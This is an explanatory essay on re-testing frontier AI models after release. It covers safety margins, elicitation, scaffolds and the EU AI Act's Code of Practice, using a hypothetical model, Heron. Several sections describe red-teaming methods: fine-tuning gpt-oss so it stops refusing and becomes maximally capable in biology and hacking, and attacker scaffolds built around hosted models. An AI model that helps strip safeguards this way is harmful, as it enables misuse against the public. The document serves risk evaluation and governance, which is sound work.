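# Re-evaluating AI models after release when their capabilities grow

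## How a released model becomes more capable

In AI governance, re-evaluation means assessing an AI model's capabilities and risks again after its release. Companies and some governments test the most advanced general-purpose models before release, largely to learn whether someone could use them to do serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. A model may do considerably more six months later because its developer has connected it to new tools, outsiders have written better software around it, or testers have become better at testing. There is no agreement on who should test the model again, how soon, or what should happen if the results are worrying.

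### From the training run to the product

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn an input text into an output text. Training sets those numbers. A developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and a program adjusts the numbers whenever the model predicts the next word badly. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reserves the term "base model" for the product of that stage. Policy writers often use the term more widely, for a trained model before anyone adds tools, surrounding software or further training, and this wider sense is more useful for discussing what happens after release. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that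 combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on its archive of radiological images. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Its effects last because it changes the model's parameters. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, list 48 ways to adapt a trained model and separate fine-tuning from prompts and retrieved documents, which change only the text the model is given.

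A scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, check its work or run in several copies. For example, Google DeepMind's engineers built Big Sleep by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger. It became the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero-day", a security flaw unknown to the software's maker (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*). Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, as opposed to during training. Letting a model work on a mathematical problem for an hour instead of a minute uses more of it. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from inference compute and from work after the first training stage, and less from making models larger.

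A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, testers might give it 71 hacking puzzles and count how many it solves. The count depends on how hard they try to draw out the model's best performance. This effort is called elicitation. If a model submits answers without checking them while it has plenty of its budget left, a tester can add a reminder to check and run the test again. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this kind of failure "spurious" in its guidelines for testers and says they should fix it before recording a score. It calls faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept a "real" failure. Testers should try to remove real failures on practice tasks, but leave them uncorrected if they recur in the final test. METR recommends measuring an improved model rather than the model as supplied because a thief or a customer will also try to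 improve it. It presented the scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet used it for a full evaluation.

A test score therefore describes a model together with a testing set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that if testers don't report how they elicited a capability, their claim about what the model can do is only a claim about their configuration.

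### Three kinds of change

Developers currently train a model, freeze its parameters, evaluate it and then deploy it. Even if the parameters never change, the evaluation can understate the model's capabilities, because the software around the model can improve or testers can discover that their first result was too low. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next update. The essay's main concern is future models that would keep learning from their users, which it described as still fairly distant for the leading models.

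Capability gains after release come in three kinds. A developer change comes from the model's own developer, through further training or new tools. An outside enhancement comes from someone else, through a new scaffold or a fine-tuned version. In a companion report on its own experiments, METR (2024) makes the same distinction between the developer's continued work and the efforts of "malicious or reckless external actors". Better measurement is the discovery that an unchanged model could already do more than anyone thought.

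A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates the difference. Its developer releases it in January after training it with 8 × 10^24 operations. Before the release, the company's testers gave it hacking puzzles, with a modest limit on the length of each attempt, and concluded that it could not break into a well-defended network.

In March the company trains Heron further on programming tasks, using 1% as much computation as the original training, and connects it to a web browser. This is a developer change. The company knows what it changed and when, and it could have rerun the tests before releasing the update.

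In July a small security firm that pays for access to Heron publishes a scaffold, software in which one copy of the model plans an intrusion, several others try different routes, and another checks their work. With it, Heron gets much further into a practice network than it did in January. Because the scaffold came from outside the company, the developer may first hear of it from a post on the internet. The company also cannot take it back, since knowledge of how to build a scaffold spreads freely once it is out, as Goemans and colleagues observe. Their real example is a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in the autumn of 2025.

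In November a government institute repeats the January puzzles with the January version of Heron and its January tools. It lets each attempt run fifty times as long and fixes a bug that had cut off the end of the instructions. Heron now solves puzzles that it failed before release. Nobody has improved it, and anyone willing to pay for longer runs could have had the same result since the winter. This earlier availability distinguishes better measurement from the July case, but the distinction is not sharp, because a new scaffold also reveals something about what was possible with the model all along.

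Real testing has produced a result much like the November episode. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran recent models on seven sets of difficult tasks for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On the five sets outside cybersecurity, they allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. On several sets, including hacking and advanced mathematics, scores kept rising well past the point where testers normally stop. Newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a fixed low limit may understate each generation's abilities by more than the last. In some runs, including all the hacking ones, the model received feedback on whether its answer was correct. This is realistic for an intruder, who can see whether a break-in has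 worked, but less so for someone asking a medical question.

Better measurement can also lower an estimate of a model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real work is messier than a benchmark. Upward corrections are a bigger problem for safety rules, because by then the model has already been released.

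### Why many rules start from the training run

Much AI regulation starts from the training run because large runs are expensive and rare, and their operations can be counted. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for this approach. A developer has to plan the computation in advance to budget for it, so a regulator can know the figure before the model exists. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. Developers also have little reason to evade the rules by cutting the computation, since that generally produces a weaker model. And because the count rises with the cost, small firms and universities mostly stay out of scope.

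The main example is the EU AI Act. Under its Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so performing 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 chips. They estimate that this much computation cost about $7 million in 2024, on what they call a rather optimistic assumption about rental rates. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) still describes the presumption as in place.

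Heim and Koessler want the computation threshold to serve only as a first filter, because computation is a rough indicator of danger. It is loosely related to how well a model predicts, as prediction is to capability and capability is to risk. Evaluations should then establish what a model above the threshold can do, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs.

Heron shows what such a filter misses. Its training run used 8 × 10^24 operations, which puts it below the European line. The further training in March added 8 × 10^22, bringing the total to 8.08 × 10^24. The company would have needed about 2 × 10^24 more to reach the line, a quarter of the original run. The new browser and the July scaffold added nothing to the count because neither involved training, and there was nothing to add in November. A training-compute threshold thus fails to register better measurement or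 outside software enhancements. It registers further training, by the developer or anyone else, only if the amount is large and the rule counts it.

Whether a rule counts the computation used in fine-tuning depends on its wording. Recital 111 of the Act includes fine-tuning, but refers to activities meant to enhance the model "prior to deployment". Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning because it usually takes only around 1% of the computation used in the first training stage. They add that many different firms fine-tune the same model many times over, so recounting for every version would be a heavy burden and provide little information. They still suggest repeating evaluations on enhanced versions periodically, and whenever a version amounts to a new model family. Afdideh and colleagues, citing the researchers Hacker and Holweg, add that some techniques substantially alter a model's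 behaviour with almost no computation, for instance by editing individual facts stored in the parameters. A test based on the number of operations may never catch these changes.

If Heron's run had used 2 × 10^25 operations, the Act's strictest rules for models would have covered it from the start. But the regulator still couldn't have learned anything about July or November from that count. A threshold only determines which models a rule covers, so the duties the rule places on those models must determine when any new test happens.

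### Monitoring, re-evaluating and acting

Those duties are of three kinds, which writers often fail to distinguish. Monitoring means tracking how people use a model, what goes wrong, and which new techniques outsiders publish. Re-evaluating means testing the model again. Acting means changing something because of the result, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

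Even careful work mixes up monitoring a model, re-testing it and acting on the results. Bengio and colleagues include fixing the problems found in their definition of post-deployment monitoring, though fixing them is already action. Goemans and colleagues list re-assessing deployed models under monitoring, next to the suggestion that developers follow public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new scaffolds. The difference matters because a company can perform one duty and neglect the others. Heron's developer might log every complaint for a year and never repeat a test. Or it might repeat the hacking tests in July, find a serious problem, file the report and leave the product unchanged. If Heron were an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, even a willing developer could do little, because nobody can recall the copies.

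A duty to re-evaluate also needs a trigger, meaning the date, change or event that makes a new test due. The March update is an obvious trigger, since the developer chooses the day. The July scaffold can trigger a test only if someone is monitoring for it. Before the November result there was no event to notice, so only a fixed date or a general improvement in testing methods would have given anyone a reason to go back to the January puzzles.

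People who accept all of this draw four different conclusions. Some would focus on the period before release, testing models rigorously enough and setting a wide enough safety margin to allow for any later gains. Others would require providers to reassess a model at set times and after specified events for as long as they offer it. A third group would leave the schedule to developers, who know their models best and can adapt faster than legislation can. A fourth group, including Goemans and colleagues, would keep rules for models but also regulate the systems that other firms build on them, the computing services that run them and the companies behind them.

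## The case for thorough testing before release, with a safety margin

People who would concentrate on testing before release usually argue that the base model limits what a scaffold can achieve. A scaffold can help a model plan, retry and check its work, but on this view it cannot supply reasoning that the model lacks. If a developer establishes the most that anyone could get the model to do, and that is comfortably below the dangerous level, later scaffolds matter little.

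METR found some support for this view in its 2024 experiments with GPT-4. It gave a simple agent 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or building a basic web service. The agent succeeded on 5% of them with the raw model from the first training stage, and on 30% with the version that OpenAI had trained further by June 2023. METR then added better tools and prompts, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score only to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI had apparently already made most of the easy gains. The evidence is weak for today's models, though. METR did not choose the tasks for their danger and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service. Goemans and colleagues also point out that extra inference compute was not very effective on earlier models.

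The developer is in the best position to run the decisive test. It has the parameters, the training software and the engineers who built the model, whereas an outside tester often has only a customer's access. Thorough testing is also expensive. METR (2024) designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, and repeating it for every released model whenever a good scaffold appears would multiply that cost. Anthropic (2026) reports that it doubled its testing interval in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. The case for early testing is stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after a bad result.

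### How a margin works

A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between a model's measured capability and the level the developer considers dangerous. Under METR's protocol, testers first measure what the model can do with good elicitation. They then adjust the score for how much further scaffolds, fine-tuning or scaling could raise it. Finally, they compare the adjusted score with a threshold, which depends on how likely a model at that level is to cause a catastrophe and how much risk is acceptable. If the adjusted score is over the threshold, the developer needs stronger safeguards before release, even if the measured score is below it.

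A lot depends on the estimate of later gains, as METR's scoring method shows. Testers group tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level L covers tasks of 4^L to 4^(L+1) minutes, so level 0 covers one to four minutes and level 3 about one to four hours. Testers add up the average success rate at each level to get a total S, then convert it into a time horizon of 4^S / 60 hours. In one of METR's examples, a model completes all the level 0 tasks, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the next four levels, and none of the longer ones. Its total is 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

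Suppose this model is Heron, and that experts set the danger threshold at a horizon of 8 hours. If the developer expects later improvements to add one point to the total, the horizon quadruples to about 6.8 hours and Heron passes. If it expects them to add a point and a half, the horizon grows eightfold to nearly 14 hours and Heron fails. The decision therefore depends on the developer's forecast as well as the test result. METR did not offer a full set of thresholds because it had none it felt able to defend. It suggested only that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if its developer then scaled it up fourfold.

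The starting measurement depends on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities. METR's guidelines separate spurious failures from real ones. Testers keep improving the agent on practice tasks until they have dealt with every major type of spurious failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. An ethical refusal counts as spurious because a little fine-tuning would probably remove it. Some failures fall between the two categories. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it to hurry could make it worse at other tasks. Testers can either fix such a failure wherever it appears, or look for a general fix on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain.

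A third party can then read the records of the final runs to confirm that the testers followed the procedure. The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR adds that, ideally, another team would later try to beat the score, and someone would compare the model's eventual performance with the projection. So even with this method, developers need some testing after release to learn whether their margins were wide enough.

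### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) set a numerical safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. It measured the margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half the operations, each operation counts double. The company aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, and it promised to test again after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning level would therefore be tested again before its effective compute passed two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

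The buffer was mainly a precaution against overshooting during training. Anthropic accounted for later improvements by counting a model as dangerous if it could reach the dangerous level through fine-tuning, tools or scaffolds costing less than 1% of its training. But the company also relied on the buffer after release. If it found that it had underestimated a released model, it would stop supplying new customers and review existing uses, and it expected the buffer to make complete withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. That expectation is reasonable only if gains after release are equivalent to less than a sixfold increase in effective compute. Researchers can check this by measuring the gains in effective compute.

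In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some of its tests had also omitted basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then rising fairly smoothly with scale, but it said it might need quantitative predictions later.

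Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and the 1% rule from the policy that month. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a precise buffer remained a goal, but the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set one. The version in force from July 2026 still has no numerical buffer.

A looser margin replaced it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), testers had to allow for the resources of a realistic attacker, leave headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the following months, and forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next full round of testing. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that estimating such effects was very difficult. If its testers could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

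That rule keeps a margin without putting a number on it, and it puts the burden of doubt on the developer. It also became harder to pass as models improved and came closer to the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But the company said that ruling out this level of capability was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

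### Worst-case tests for open-weight models

A company that has doubts about a model on its own servers can add filters, screen customers or restrict access. It loses these options once anyone can download the parameters, and a user can then fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A useful test of such a model therefore has to cover what it could do after an attacker has modified it.

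OpenAI ran such a test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million for computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do, they used OpenAI's best techniques for reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for successful answers.

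The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles with standard intrusion tools and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

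The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed much like o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model. The extra training made no clear difference in cybersecurity. Without hints, every model tested, including o3, failed in all five simulated networks. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

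According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This is good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done in August 2025, and weaker evidence about later years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was limited and included no real zero-day flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had already got better results from more elaborate ones. They also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.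 Their comparison with other open-weight models is cautious, since they did not fine-tune those models and so probably overstated their own model's lead. But they point out that comparing each release with its rivals could let a series of small advances add up to a dangerous level.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives a more general reason for caution. A developer can bound a deployment's risk by having testers stand in for its users, provided the testers are at least as capable of causing harm. But the developer probably cannot find a team to stand in for the whole machine learning research community, which may keep improving an open model for years. Redwood Research therefore recommends forecasting and monitoring these improvements.

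Later work has broadened the worst-case test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists performance after hostile fine-tuning as something to evaluate before release. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies the idea to models built for biological data and assumes an attacker who can fine-tune them on public datasets or probe their internal representations.

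Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, and want developers to consider other kinds of tampering, such as merging models or editing parameters directly. They also want a wider safety margin, so that an open-weight model counts as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a model its developer hosts, but they give no figure for the difference.

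For models of intermediate risk, Tse and colleagues suggest releasing in stages. The developer of GLM-5.3 first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then broadened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Releasing in stages gives outsiders time to find better scaffolds while the developer can still keep the weights private. Some of the gains that a safety margin would otherwise have to predict can then appear before the developer publishes the weights, which is irreversible.

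### Whether the base model remains the constraint

The cybersecurity results for gpt-oss fit the view that the base model matters most. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, and practice at hacking did not fix them. Goemans and colleagues, who want rules that cover more than the model, raise an objection to their own position, which is that base model capabilities "still constrain what scaffolding or inference scaling can achieve". Many of the best-known demonstrations of powerful scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If scaffolds need such models to be dangerous, regulators can achieve most of their aims by controlling the models.

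Goemans and colleagues reply that danger also depends on how many people can reach a given capability. Cheap gains let poorly equipped groups do more, even if the highest capability anyone can reach stays the same. A new way of using inference compute brought Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, level with larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, also open-weight, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues conclude that governments and developers should supplement model-level rules.

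The strength of the reply depends on why a developer thought its model safe to release. If Heron's developer finds that even its best engineers cannot bring the model near a dangerous level, a scaffold that makes the same performance cheaper changes little. But if the engineers do reach that level after six weeks and $2 million, the company might release Heron because few criminals could afford the effort. The July scaffold might then cut the cost to a few hundred dollars without raising the model's maximum capability, and a margin measured in capability would not reflect the change.

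## The case for a duty that follows the model: the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under a recurring duty to reassess a released model, developers would check the forecast behind its safety margin against experience. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early proposal of this kind. It suggested that developers repeat a "lightweight version" of the pre-release risk assessment on every deployed model, for example every three months, and again before any large update.

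Each repeat assessment would take account of the enhancement techniques that had appeared since the last one. Developers would learn of these by watching what customers build on their models and following publications on new methods. If a repeat assessment put a model in a higher risk category, its developer would promptly tighten the safeguards. Developers would also keep the legal and technical means to withdraw a model at short notice. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that a developer should therefore hold back a model's parameters until publishing them appears sufficiently safe, and generally avoid uses in which a sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous.

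Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey in which 97% of 51 experts agreed that leading AI companies should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. Three months was only an example, and they noted that a "large" update would need a more precise definition. They also suggested that a model with no known severe risks, but with much uncertainty about it, could lose its special monitoring after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of danger. That is risky, because a good scaffold could just as easily appear after the monitoring ends.

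### What the Act requires

The EU AI Act made continuing assessment a legal duty for systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models subject to its strictest rules, but it doesn't set how often this must happen. Article 55 obliges providers to evaluate each of these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use. In the preamble, *Recital 114* (European Commission) is clearer about timing. Providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" along its whole lifecycle. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty of its own. A provider could therefore argue that after release it must update its risk assessment but need not rerun the tests.

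Training computation is only one way into this category. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Heron, at 8 × 10^24 operations, is below that threshold but could still come under these rules after the July scaffold, if the Commission attributed the improved performance to the model itself. However, the most advanced models will probably also have improved by July, so a mid-sized model would have to improve faster than they do to catch up.

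Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can request a reassessment six months after the designation, but must give new reasons.

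The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to Articles 51, 52 and 55. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces the second paragraph of Article 111 and adds a fourth, but leaves the third unchanged. Under that third paragraph, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

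A duty that follows the model also lasts only as long as the model stays in scope, and the scope may shrink. The European Commission says the threshold of 10^25 operations is under review. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked for a narrower scope in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Raising the threshold would keep the burden on the most advanced models, but it could also exempt older models from re-evaluation while people still use them and build better scaffolds for them.

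### Light tests, monitoring and a stated breaking point

The Code of Practice supplies the timetable that the Act lacks. Independent experts wrote this voluntary document, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how companies that sign the Code (signatories) can meet their duties under Article 55. Its definition of a model covers different versions of that model, including versions with access to different tools, so a company cannot escape the commitments by calling an upgraded Heron a new product built on an old model.

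Measure 1.2 creates two levels of assessment. The lower level consists of light evaluations, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. The signatory chooses these points and justifies them in its Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances, which are the tools, computing power and other resources available to the model. A company could promise a light test every three months, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed, or each time it doubles the inference compute it offers customers. It could also choose to test much less often. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted Framework, so it can see what the company has chosen.

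The upper level is a full assessment. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before release and whenever it is due to update its Model Report, the risk report it gives the AI Office. It need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Light tests, monitoring or a serious incident can also lead it to widen its assessment or run the full process.

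Monitoring runs from release until the provider retires the model. Under Measure 3.5, its purpose is to learn whether the risks could have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories and forums. A signatory must take this list into account but need not use every method. If it runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there as well.

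Under the same measure, signatories give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where it exists. Evaluators need the version with few safeguards because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Such evaluators could produce Heron's November result even if the company did not plan to look at the January puzzles again.

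Under Measure 7.2, a signatory explains in its Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margin it has used. Measure 4.1 requires this margin to allow for later capability gains and for weak elicitation, so the signatory has to forecast the model's capabilities as well as test them. The signatory also lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which makes a bad result easier to recognise later. Heron's developer might write that its justification fails if any public scaffold lets the model complete a particular practice intrusion. If it writes this in January, it will find it harder to dismiss such a result in July. But the company drafts the list itself, and a vague or narrow condition would be of little use.

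### When the Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification in it. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

1. A condition that the signatory listed in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
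3. People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways, or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. Testing methods have materially improved, new developments have undermined the old tests as a guide to the real world, or there are other reasons to think the assessment materially inaccurate.

These examples cover all three kinds of capability gain. A developer change falls under the second example, an outside enhancement under the third or fifth, and better measurement under the fifth. The fifth is also the broadest. Read literally, it would make a major advance in testing methods anywhere a ground for updating the report on every model the advance affects, even before anyone had applied the new method to those models.

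A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version on the market. In every other case, it should finish them "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update. Once its own governance bodies have approved an update, the signatory has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. To ease a release, it may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and immediately receives an interim report with the main safety justification.

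A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market, even if no event has triggered an update. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

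Appendix 2 defines that status by comparing the new model with a reference model. For example, a company might sell a small, cheap version of its flagship and want to avoid testing both in full. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the company can skip the six-monthly update, the independent evaluation before release and the free access for outside evaluators afterwards.

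This saves a lot of repetitive work, but it has two weaknesses. First, a model can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment if it was on the market before July 2025, the company knows it well, and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Second, if a new scaffold improves the flagship and the small version equally, their benchmark scores still match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the change. The appendix partly deals with this. If the reference model loses its status, the company must find another within six months or apply the full requirements to the models that depended on it. Those models may therefore go without a new assessment for up to half a year after a problem is found in the reference model.

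### How hard the testers must try

Repeating the old test in the old way would have missed the November result. Appendix 3.2 addresses this by tying elicitation to what outsiders can do. In a full assessment, testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, adapting inference compute, scaffolds and tools and fine-tuning the model where necessary. They must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are studying. They must also match the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users are likely to have, including those already in use with similar models.

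This standard rises without anyone amending the Code. When a skilled team publishes an intrusion scaffold, amateurs can use it too, so a scenario about amateurs then requires a tougher test than it did in January. The standard also depends on the scenario. A company that imagines lone amateurs can stop testing much earlier than one that imagines a state-sponsored group. For cybersecurity, Samwald and colleagues describe one class of attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but they give no such figures for the misusers whom testers have to match.

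For full assessments, Appendix 3.4 also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, and calls for computing budgets that allow long runs and engineers who can fix bugs that lower the scores. The light evaluations are exempt from all of Appendix 3, so the tests a company runs most often may be the least likely to show what a model can do with a better scaffold or fifty times the inference compute.

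Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, offer or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will not be, it must add safeguards, restrict the model through its licence or terms of use, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary", and then assess the risks again. This links re-evaluation to action, which many rules do not do, but the signatory still judges the risks by criteria that it wrote.

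### Six months with a released model

Suppose Heron's developer signs the Code and releases a successor, Heron 2, on 11 January 2027. Heron 2 was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and is the company's most capable model. In the Model Report, the company argues that Heron 2 cannot break into a well-defended network. It adds that this argument would fail if publicly available software let the model complete a specified practice intrusion.

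In month 2, on 11 March, the company wants to connect Heron 2 to a web browser and let it run programs. The Code lists new tools as an example of a material change, and the company controls the launch date. If the effect is material, the company must complete the full assessment and update the report before customers get the tools. Allowing 20 business days for the tests, it should start by about 11 February. If it decides the effect is immaterial, it can launch at once, subject only to any light test its Framework requires for new tools.

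In month 4, on 11 May, a stranger publishes a scaffold that lets Heron 2 complete the practice intrusion. The company had no chance to test this before release, and its time to respond starts only when it becomes aware of the scaffold, say on 18 May, when an engineer sees it on a forum. The condition in the Model Report has now been met, so the company must carry out a full assessment and update the report within a reasonable amount of time. A quick company might finish 20 business days of testing by 15 June and give the AI Office the update a week later. The Code sets no date by which a slow company would clearly be in breach. But if the company can already foresee in May that the risk will prove unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take protective measures, such as blocking accounts that run the scaffold, without waiting for the paperwork.

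In month 5, on 11 June, a government institute reports that the January version of Heron 2, unchanged and with its original tools, solves many more hacking puzzles when each attempt can run for longer. The result suggests that the January assessment was materially inaccurate, which is a ground for an update, again within a reasonable amount of time. The company could add the longer runs to the assessment it began in May, but it would then finish that assessment later.

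The six-month date is 11 July. If the company has sent the AI Office no update since January, one is due then, because the browser has changed the model's affordances. If it filed an update in March, it would probably count six months from then and expect the next deadline in September. Measure 7.6 does not specify the starting point, but it exempts a model that has not changed since the last report, which supports counting from that report. The company could also skip the July update if it planned to release a more capable Heron 3 by early August. The measure has no rule for a delay in that release.

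### What the wording leaves open

The Code's glossary does not define "materially", the word that determines whether the March launch can go ahead without a full assessment. The company makes the first decision, and a full assessment would delay its product by about a month. It might also add tools one at a time, so that no single addition is material. The natural reading is that the model should be compared with the one described in the last report, so that small changes add up, but the Code does not state this outright.

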